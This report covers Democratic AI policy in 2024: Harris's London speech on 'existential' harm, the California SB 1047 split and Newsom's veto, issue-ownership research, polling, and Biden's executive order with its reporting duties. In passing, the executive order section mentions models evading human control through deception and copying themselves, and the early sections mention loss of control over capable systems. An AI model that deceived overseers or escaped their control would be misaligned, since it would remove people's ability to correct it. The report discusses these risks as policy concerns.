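# Democratic AI messaging in 2024 and the party's internal split over safety rules

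## The two kinds of AI harm and who spoke for Democrats in 2024

In the 2024 US election cycle, leading Democrats talked about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly as a source of discrimination, fraud, faked images and lost jobs. President Joe Biden's administration also acted on rarer but larger dangers, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. This second concern split the party in California. Democrats in the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

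Vice President Kamala Harris was the first candidate to mention AI in a general-election presidential debate, according to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024). In her debate with Donald Trump on September 10, 2024, she spoke about winning a technological race, not about either kind of AI harm.

### Present harms, catastrophic risk and existential risk

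Present harms are those already documented: biased decisions, wrongful arrests, fraud, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), and disinformation. In one example from the campaign, voters got phone calls before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary that used an AI imitation of Biden's voice to urge them to stay home (Fortune, 2024).

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass deaths or very large damage. The standard example is a model that gives an attacker the missing expertise to make a biological weapon. Existential risk is the narrower risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future, for instance because people lose control of a system more capable than they are. An epidemic that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but leave humanity's future intact, so a person can worry a great deal about the first risk and think the second far-fetched.

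Politicians in 2024 often confused the two. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which the eight House Democrats complained that SB 1047 dwelt on "hypothetical existential risks", although the bill was about large-scale harm well short of extinction. The confusion had some basis, because the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backed the bill, had earlier collected signatures from 350 researchers, executives and engineers for a warning about existential risk. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI scientist who had left Google, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Harris had also stretched the word "existential", in a London speech, to cover harms that wreck one person's life. The word alone is therefore poor evidence of what a Democrat in this period was worried about.

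The distinction matters for lawmaking because a rule aimed at one kind of harm can miss the other. The ban on AI voice impersonation proposed in the 2024 Democratic platform could punish whoever arranged the New Hampshire calls, but it would not require companies to check, before releasing a new model, whether it can help design a pathogen. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to disclose how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. But far cheaper models, which the bill would not have covered, can clone a voice or rank patients or job applicants unfairly. In his veto message, Newsom made a related complaint, that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

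Counting AI laws can therefore be misleading. Tony Samp, who leads AI policy work at the law firm DLA Piper, correctly told Roll Call that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills, in areas such as deepfakes, data transparency and labeling. But Scientific American was also correct when it wrote that autumn that no state or federal safety law had yet addressed the most powerful forms of AI.

Some measures serve both purposes. A government body that tests models can look for both bias and weapons knowledge, and reporting requirements for new systems give officials information they can use for either purpose. Which harm these measures address depends on what officials must look for.

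### Who could speak for the party

American parties have no single voice, and on AI the Democrats had at least five.

The White House could act without Congress. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a system for companies to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) predicted that Congress would probably deadlock and that the Commerce Department would therefore still have heavy influence over AI policy if Harris won. But the next president can cancel an executive order, and the Republican platform promised to cancel this one.

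Biden was the presumptive Democratic nominee until July 21, 2024. Harris then replaced him, with Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota as her running mate. She had played an active part in the administration's AI policy, so her 2023 statements as vice president are also part of her record as a candidate.

The party's platform committee produced a 92-page platform. According to Miller and Iyer (2024), in *US Election*, the committee finished it in July, before Biden withdrew, and delegates ratified it at the August convention in Chicago. It is therefore good evidence of what Democrats around Biden could agree on, but weaker evidence of what Harris wanted. Platforms are not binding, and Miller and Iyer compare them to wish lists but add that they are not empty.

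Members of Congress speak for themselves and their districts. They can introduce bills, but Republicans controlled the House in 2024, so no Democratic bill could become law without Republican votes. Members can also write letters, which take less effort and sometimes have more effect. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California led the eight members who wrote to Newsom on August 15. A few days later, a photographer took a picture of Lofgren and Newsom sitting together at the convention.

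Another group of Democrats ran California: Newsom, the legislature's large Democratic majorities, and state senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047. Unlike their colleagues in Washington, they could pass a binding law without Republican help.

When these voices conflict, it seems right to give the most weight to acts with legal force (an order, a statute, a veto), then to what the nominee told voters, then to the platform, and the least to a letter from a handful of representatives. This ranking is rough, because a letter that helps bring about a veto has mattered more than a letter usually does.

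### Why California's rules reach the largest companies

SB 1047 would have covered any AI developer doing business in California, as Scientific American points out. A firm in Seattle or London could have avoided the bill only by giving up its Californian customers, which few large companies would do. That reach is probably a more important reason the bill mattered outside the state than the one people usually give, which is that so many AI companies are based there. Newsom noted in his veto message that California has 32 of the world's top 50, but a company can move its headquarters.

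A developer trains a model once and offers much the same model everywhere. If California requires a safety plan for that model, users in Ohio also get whatever protection the plan provides, and companies bear the cost nationally. This is why members of Congress took such an interest in a state bill.

In 2024, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, so there was little federal law to preempt, or override, state rules on AI. A few dozen politicians in Sacramento could therefore write what would have been, in practice, national rules.

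### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2024

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- November 2023: Harris gives the London speech, leads the US delegation to Britain's AI safety summit and announces the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body to write guidance for AI models and test them.
- January 2024: The fake Biden calls reach New Hampshire voters.
- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
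- July 2024: Democrats finish their draft platform. Biden leaves the race on July 21 and endorses Harris.
- August 15, 2024: Eight House Democrats from California ask Newsom to veto SB 1047. Pelosi announces opposition the next day.
- August 19–22, 2024: The Democratic convention meets in Chicago and adopts the platform.
- Late August 2024: The California legislature passes SB 1047.
- September 10, 2024: Harris mentions AI in the debate with Trump.
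- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- November 5, 2024: Trump defeats Harris.

### Issue ownership, and four questions

Political scientists' concept of issue ownership is more precise than the question of whether a party "took responsibility" for a danger. A party owns an issue when voters see it as more committed to the problem and better able to handle it. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term in 1983, and John Petrocik brought it wide attention. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) examines the elections from 1960 to 1992, using news coverage, voters' own accounts of the country's important problems, and their votes. Candidates stressed different problems from their opponents. Election results followed the problems voters cared about, and those concerns affected individual votes even after Petrocik controlled for the standard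 predictors.

According to the theory, candidates talk about the issues where they already have the better reputation. A party with no reputation on a new danger such as catastrophic AI risk therefore has little reason to campaign on it, and is unlikely to gain a reputation without doing so.

*How parties can shape their competence reputations* (Stiers and Dassonneville, 2024) quotes Petrocik's view that a party comes to own an issue through "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation" toward the problems in question. In *Partisan Priorities*, the political scientist Patrick Egan used four decades of opinion surveys and records of lawmaking and spending to test whether voters credit a party with an issue because they like its policies, because it gets better results, or because it puts the issue first. He rejects the first two explanations. He argues that Democrats own health care,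 education and the environment, and Republicans own taxes, crime and national security, because each party passes major laws and spends money on those issues when in power. If Egan is right, speeches about AI do much less than statutes to help a party own the issue.

Egan also limits the idea to goals that nearly everyone shares, such as clean air or safe streets. Preventing an AI-assisted attack looks like a goal of that kind. In a June 2024 poll reported by Time, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach, one that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, over moving as fast as possible. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, ran the poll, and the wording made caution easy to choose. Still, the identical figures show no sign of a partisan divide.

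Stiers and Dassonneville later combined data on 130 parties in 108 elections across 18 countries. When an opposition party gave one more percentage point of its manifesto to an issue, the share of voters who thought it the most competent party on that issue rose by almost 0.18 points. For governing parties they found no significant link. Democrats held the White House in 2024, so on this evidence a few more paragraphs about AI in the platform would have done very little to make voters see them as the most competent party on AI. In their experiment with 1,600 Dutch respondents, who chose between invented parties, attention to an issue helped governing parties too, though it helped opposition parties more. In the United States, even a good reputation on an issue may sway only some voters. In *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*, a prompt about owned issues shifted the voting intentions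 of pure independents but not those of partisans.

Neither party had a clear advantage with the public on AI in 2024. In April, Elon University Poll's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024) found that 24% of adults thought Biden would do a better job with the development of AI and 22% thought Trump would, a gap inside the margin of error. Another 29% said neither and 23% were not sure. The same respondents had clearer preferences on more familiar issues, favoring Biden by 39% to 26% on health care and Trump by 41% to 29% on immigration. In January, AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* likewise found more voters unsure whom to trust on AI (36%) than trusting Biden (32%) or Trump (29%).

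Established reputations tend to last. *How Stable Is Political Parties’ Issue Ownership?* finds more stability than change over time, across many countries. But AI was too new for either party to have a reputation to preserve, and two years later the picture was only a little clearer:

- In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.
- In mid-September a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead on AI by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error, as reported by Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
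- Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. AI drew the largest share without an opinion, 16%, of the seven issues in the survey.
- In October a left-leaning pollster, in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), found 32% trusting Democrats, 23% trusting Trump and Republicans, and 44% trusting neither or unsure.

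The poll results are hard to reconcile, probably in part because some polls made it easier than others to answer "neither". A bigger problem is that the questions cover AI as a whole, so the polls cannot separate views on one kind of harm from views on the other. A voter who trusts Democrats to stop deepfakes may have no view about who would prevent an AI-assisted epidemic.

What Democrats did is easier to establish than what voters thought of it. Petrocik's definition and Egan's findings suggest four questions to ask of each episode:

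1. Did Democrats name catastrophic risk, in words a listener could tell apart from fraud or bias?
2. Did they propose binding rules for it, with legal consequences for a company that ignored them?
3. Did they campaign on it, by putting it before voters as a reason to choose Democrats?
4. Did they stand by it when allies objected, including fellow Democrats and friendly companies?

The fourth goes somewhat beyond Petrocik, who wrote of voters' belief in a party's sincerity. Opposition from allies is a fair test of a party's sincerity because giving way to them is so easy, but the test should not be too strict. Democrats own health care, yet Egan recounts how labor unions helped kill a national health insurance plan in the mid-1970s because it did not go far enough, and how similar complaints splintered liberal support for President Bill Clinton's plan in the early 1990s. The party kept returning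 to the issue until it passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. By that standard, one vetoed bill proves little, and what Democrats did about catastrophic risk after September 2024 matters as much as the veto.

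## Harris's London speech on what counts as existential

On November 1, 2023, a year before the election, Harris gave a 16-minute speech about AI at the US embassy in London. The first international AI safety summit, hosted by British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, opened the same day at Bletchley Park, and Harris was due there on the second day. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from CSIS, explains that Sunak's government deliberately limited the summit to the safety of models at the research frontier. Harris argued in her speech for a broader definition of AI safety.

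### What Harris said

According to the White House transcript, Harris began with the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, then turned to its dangers. Her first examples were cyberattacks on a scale never seen before and AI-designed biological weapons "that could endanger the lives of millions". She said people often call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She added that they were "without question" profound and required global action.

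Harris said other threats were already causing harm and "also feel existential" to many people. If a faulty algorithm kicks a senior off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and democracy when people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction.

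Harris concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

Harris spent most of the rest of the speech on policy. She announced the US AI Safety Institute and described the executive order that Biden had signed two days earlier, including its requirement that AI developers give the government their safety test results. Thirty countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, and ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to AI in the public interest. She called the companies' voluntary safety commitments only "an initial step" because, she said, without regulation some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. She also asked for legislation but named no bill.

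Harris was using "existential" loosely even before she mentioned the senior and his health plan, since humanity would survive a weapon that killed millions. She also left out people losing control of AI systems, the danger that fits the word best. That danger was on the summit's agenda, as Markey and Jacobs (2023) had noted in a letter to her the day before.

### Real cases like her four examples

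Harris named no actual victims. Cases close to her first three examples are easy to find, though the details often differ from hers.

**The senior.** The best-documented cases involve older people who kept their health plan but were refused care under it. They had Medicare Advantage, the version of the federal health program for seniors run by private insurers. In March 2023 the health news outlet STAT investigated how the insurer UnitedHealth used nH Predict, an algorithm that projects how long a patient will need rehabilitation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected number of days.

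Two weeks after Harris spoke, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over AI denials in its Medicare Advantage plans. Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* that a judge dismissed several of their claims in February 2025 but let the contract claims proceed. Becker's also reported that another judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over a wide range of documents. Georgetown Law's docket for the case lists filings as late as September 2026.

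The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), it reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. In one internal test, an automated model made decisions faster and denied more requests. Company minutes attributed the additional denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The investigators did not establish that software caused the overall rise, and the insurers said that humans made all final denials.

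In July 2026 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to UnitedHealthcare about newer findings by federal inspectors. The company had reversed 99.7% of the refusals of nursing-facility care that patients appealed, according to the subcommittee (2026). This is strong evidence that those refusals were wrong, but it doesn't show whether a machine or a person was to blame.

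Of Harris's four examples, the woman's has the closest match in a real case. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and AI-generated nude images. He sent one victim's co-workers fake pornographic videos of her and mentioned victims' home addresses in his threats. Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI forgeries. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

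**The father.** In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. They held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded detention facility, where he had to sleep on a cement floor, according to the Detroit newspaper Metro Times. In June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change how its police use the technology (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States who had suffered something similar (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026).

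Harris's description of facial recognition as "biased" is harder to check. Most of the 15 are Black, and federal tests have found bias in most facial recognition algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups, and the man in the latest case is white. Careless police work probably explains part of the problem.

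Harris's claim about disinformation is the hardest to document because it concerns the whole public. In a letter that The Tech Oversight Project (2023) organized, advocacy groups thanked her for the speech and pointed to deepfake videos in Slovakia's election and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader. The groups gave no evidence that the videos changed any votes, and they described the Starmer recording as discredited, so at least some people could still tell fact from fiction. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire two months later are further proof that people try to deceive voters with AI, but none of these examples shows that a public has lost the ability to tell what is true.

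### Where the idea came from

Harris had made her name partly by protecting consumers. After she met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) cited her work as California's attorney general to protect seniors from online scammers. Her office also often mentioned that she had prosecuted online harassment. She was therefore familiar with the problems of seniors and harassed women well before London.

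On July 12 Harris met ten consumer, labor and civil rights leaders at the White House, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, a youth group. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists the harms they described: AI-enabled scams against seniors, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. Shuler told TheGrio afterwards that she was pleased the White House felt the urgency of the moment (*VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023).

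Alexandra Reeve Givens, a guest at the roundtable who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, made an argument close to the one Harris would make in London. She warned that attention to generative AI and the long-term risks of very capable models could distract from what AI was already doing to Americans. She said the administration should keep working on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too", according to the text of her remarks in *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights* (Givens, 2023). She also called the choice between innovation and protection a false one.

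Harris more likely invited guests who already agreed with her than learned this position from them. She used the phrase "false choice" on the day of the meeting and again in London, but the White House had put the phrase and the three examples in a background note for reporters before the meeting began. Gaynor (2023) reproduces the note in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*, and one line still refers to "tomorrow's meeting".

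In mid-October 2023, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Pramila Jayapal led a group of Democrats, including Representative Sara Jacobs of California, in asking Biden to build the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into the coming executive order (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). The Blueprint is a set of nonbinding principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy. On October 31, Jacobs and Markey wrote to Harris with 21 other Democrats, including Representatives Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan, and asked her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit.

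Harris gave her speech the day after the letter from Markey and Jacobs arrived, so the letter can hardly have inspired it. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) records a White House official telling reporters that Harris had often asked "existential to whom?" when she talked about AI. The letter is better evidence of how much support the idea had among Democrats in Congress. Markey and Jacobs wanted Harris to talk about algorithms that decide who gets housing, credit, jobs and schooling, but none of her four examples covered these. They also mentioned global security risks only in a subordinate clause, as "an important priority", whereas Harris put them first.

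In a joint statement, both called Harris's definition "a significant step in the right direction" and said Congress had to pass comprehensive laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London*, 2023).

### How people received the speech

Sunak told Harris that evening that the speech was "incredibly significant". But some executives and lawmakers in Britain suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit, as Reuters (2023) reported in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks*. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, so some guests might have had to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI firm, complained that this "undermines the core focus here". British officials denied being worried, though one admitted they would prefer guests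 to stay.

Supporters heard the speech as a change of priorities. The advocacy groups behind the thank-you letter, which included Encode Justice and the consumer group Public Citizen, praised Harris for "shifting public attention" to immediate harms. In announcing the letter, The Tech Oversight Project contrasted these harms with "industry-led talking points" that obscured what people were going through. At the summit the next day, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said Harris had called wrongful imprisonment and the loss of health coverage existential risks (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). Kak's brief account did not mention bioweapons. The New York Times ran the headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", which the White House included in its roundup of coverage, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*.

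The speech resurfaced in the campaign on July 22, 2024, the day after Biden withdrew. The Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) approvingly recirculated press coverage that had called the speech a "gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit.

AI safety advocates disagreed about the speech when they later compared Harris with Trump. Some thought she had mentioned catastrophe only out of politeness to her British hosts. They argued that nobody who truly feared human extinction would mention it alongside one man's problem with his insurer. Others replied that politicians' private beliefs matter less than their policies, and that the administration's record was better evidence than any speech. At least one person who had cited the speech to show that Harris worried about extinction accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage.

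The definition seems to have caused little stir among conservatives. The Washington Times (2023) covered the speech as foreign news, describing Harris's effort to win overseas partners over to the White House's ideas on regulation. The July meeting had given critics easier material. The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris explains AI at meeting* (2023) led with her remark that AI is "kind of a fancy thing" and "two letters". Both articles show that conservative outlets were paying attention to how Harris talked about AI, but they reveal little about what conservatives thought of her argument.

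### Did Harris widen "safety" or empty "existential"?

Admirers of the speech say Harris broadened AI safety to include present harms without dropping any existing concerns. Her critics say she weakened the word "existential" so much that the danger of extinction lost its special claim to attention.

The wording mostly supports the admirers on safety. Harris put the catastrophic threats first, called the others "additional", and asked for action on all of them. The White House told reporters in a briefing that she believed "we can and must address both categories of harm". She also said enough to pass the first of the four issue-ownership tests, since listeners could easily distinguish a biological weapon that could endanger millions from a faulty insurance algorithm.

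But the critics have a point about emphasis. Harris never returned to bioweapons or large cyberattacks after defining AI safety. When she listed "predictable threats" that the administration had worked on, she chose deepfakes, privacy violations and algorithmic discrimination. According to the same briefing, she was responding to people who wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophe. Her response can fairly be called a gentle rebuke.

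Some critics wrongly counted every policy in the speech as addressing only present harms. The reporting rules, the new institute, and the companies' promise to keep their models secure from bad actors can address both present harms and catastrophic ones. But Harris did not connect any of these measures to the weapons she had mentioned ten minutes earlier, so listeners who did not already know what the tests were for would not have learned it from her.

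The critics have a stronger case about the word "existential". In ordinary English, its meaning depends on whose existence is in question, so "existential for him" makes sense, and the word also fits a threat that could destroy a democracy. But in AI policy, it had a narrower meaning. Williams went home after 30 hours and won a settlement. His arrest was not trivial, but it was a different kind of event from those the narrower meaning covers, and using the same word for both makes them harder to distinguish.

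The loss would matter most when the two kinds of harm compete for the same money or staff. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. That averages a thousand deaths a year, which officials could weigh against the damage from wrongful arrests and denied care. They might still decide to spend more on the present harms, which are certain and often cheaper to fix. Harris's definition counts both kinds of harm as existential but doesn't help officials choose between them.

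Her examples were still probably good politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public, while concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. Harris used different examples, but a man without health coverage is similarly close to home. She has stayed with this approach. In an interview with Fortune about *107 Days*, her book on the campaign, she again raised misinformation and worried that government policy could come too late.

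### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many people shared Givens's worry about distraction in 2023, and it is one of the better reasons for giving a speech like Harris's. At the time nobody had much evidence either way. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the worry was justified in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

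The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated existential and immediate risks on up to three scales, which covered whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

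| Study | Date (2024) | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 2 | May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36, both on 10-point scales |
| 3 | June | 4,800 in the US | No clear change on any of the three measures |

As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only sign of this is a drop in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the estimate was slightly positive. The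 second study also found a rise in likelihood, but it was not significant after the correction either. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Ten-point scales may leave too little room at the top, or many people may understand "existential" much as Harris used it.

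*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary by someone who takes extinction risk seriously, welcomed the result but objected to Hoes's reference to "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. Hoes put the point more carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

"Automatically" is a sensible word, because the experiments have limits. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, accepts that the findings count against distraction in individuals but considers the question still open for institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention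 are scarce. The published tests also measured whether talk of extinction makes people care less about bias, while Harris's critics feared the reverse, that calling bias "existential" would make officials care less about extinction.

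## The Biden administration's executive order and AI Safety Institute

In London, Harris mostly gave examples of present harms. But the Biden administration used its strongest legal power over AI developers to address catastrophic risk. It dealt with present harms mainly through guidance, reports and rules for federal agencies.

### Promises from 15 companies

The administration started with voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. Eight more joined in September. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the promises resulted from a meeting Harris held with chief executives in May 2023.

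The promises carried no penalties, and each company largely decided for itself what counted as keeping them. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covered much the same issues, but no such federal regulations have followed.

### The duty to report on the largest models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Harris left the last of these dangers out of her speech two days later. A model met the order's definition even if its developer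 had added safeguards against misuse.

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about American industry's ability to support national defense. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The requirement was therefore legally binding, though the fine would be small for a company that can afford to train such a model.

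Officials used the amount of computing used in training as a simple way to tell which models might be dangerous before anyone had tested them. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because specialized biology models need much less computing. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report their location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold for models in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

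Developers had to tell the government three things:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run it) and how they guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about the results

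Until the government published testing guidance, the third item included any tests on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself. But the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a careless company might have had no bad results to disclose.

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. It then proposed a permanent rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, the day after Harris debated Trump. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all or virtually all models then in use fell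 below the threshold for models, so the rule mostly applied to models that did not exist yet. Commerce left biology models for a separate survey, even though officials often cited biological weapons.

The Commerce Department said little about what it would do if a company reported something alarming. Because the Defense Production Act covers industrial capacity, the department had to justify safety reports as information about the defense industry. Officials would use the reports to judge whether to encourage AI development, which models were reliable enough for military products, and whether the country needed protection from enemies using AI. They also mentioned ensuring adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

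If a company had reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials could have asked the company to wait, prepared defenses, or asked Congress for a law. The reporting requirement didn't allow them to stop the release. They normally couldn't have warned the public either, because the Defense Production Act keeps such reports confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The requirement would have given the government a valuable early warning, but much less than a safety standard would.

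### Biological weapons and the market for DNA

An attacker who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI model still needs physical material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA from a supplier. Biden's order therefore dealt with DNA suppliers as well as AI developers.

Biden's executive order used federal research money to press suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but did not require them to do so. The White House science office had 180 days to write standards for identifying dangerous sequences and checking customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the standards. The Department of Homeland Security would stress-test the screening.

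The plan's weakness was that someone planning an attack would probably not have a federal grant and could look for a supplier that did not screen. But a supplier that wanted university customers would have had to set up screening, and might well have applied it to everyone. Small suppliers were probably the least certain part of the plan, since a determined buyer could succeed if even a few of them did not screen.

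The order's other biosecurity provisions mostly required studies and reviews. Homeland Security had to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction and recommend how to regulate models that could. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Agencies also had to check whether data they planned to publish could help train a model to design weapons.

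### Civil rights, consumers and workers

The sections on present harms touched far more of daily life, but they created few new duties for companies. Harris's four London examples show the pattern:

| Harris's example | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| A senior loses his health plan | A health department task force to plan for safe use of AI, including in health financing and benefits |
| A woman's partner threatens her with deepfakes | A Commerce report on ways to stop AI from producing intimate images of real people without consent |
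| A father goes to prison because of facial recognition | A Justice Department report on AI in criminal justice, including police surveillance and forensic analysis |
| People cannot tell fact from fiction | A Commerce report on labeling AI content, then guidance for agencies on marking their own |

None of these would have stopped the harm by itself. A president can't command Detroit's police department, and the order addressed insurers only through a plan that might not lead to regulation.

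Biden had even less control over independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which the order left out of its definition of "agency". He "encouraged" them to consider using their existing powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy. This sometimes worked. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a law on robocalls already covered AI-generated voices.

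The order required the Labor Department to publish principles for employers on job losses, surveillance and working conditions. Other agencies only had to consider encouraging employers to adopt them. The department also had to remind employers that they must pay people for all the hours they work, even when software monitors them. That reminder was relevant to the warehouse trackers Harris had heard about at her July roundtable, although pay is only part of the problem when workers skip breaks.

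The order's firmest protections applied to the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office had to set minimum safeguards for any federal use of AI that affected people's rights or safety. These included checking for discrimination, telling people when AI was involved, and giving them a human review and a remedy if a decision went against them. For someone whose federal benefits depended on an algorithm, these safeguards could matter more than the order's requirements for frontier developers. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer.

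The administration could use softer tools against present harms because existing law already covered some of them, so its choice of tools doesn't show that it cared less about those harms. The Fair Housing Act's ban on racial discrimination, for example, applies whether or not a landlord uses software to choose tenants, so guidance on tenant-screening software had a statute behind it. No comparable federal law governed AI models that could help design a pathogen. Biden needed to create a new duty for those models, and the Defense Production Act was the closest authority he had.

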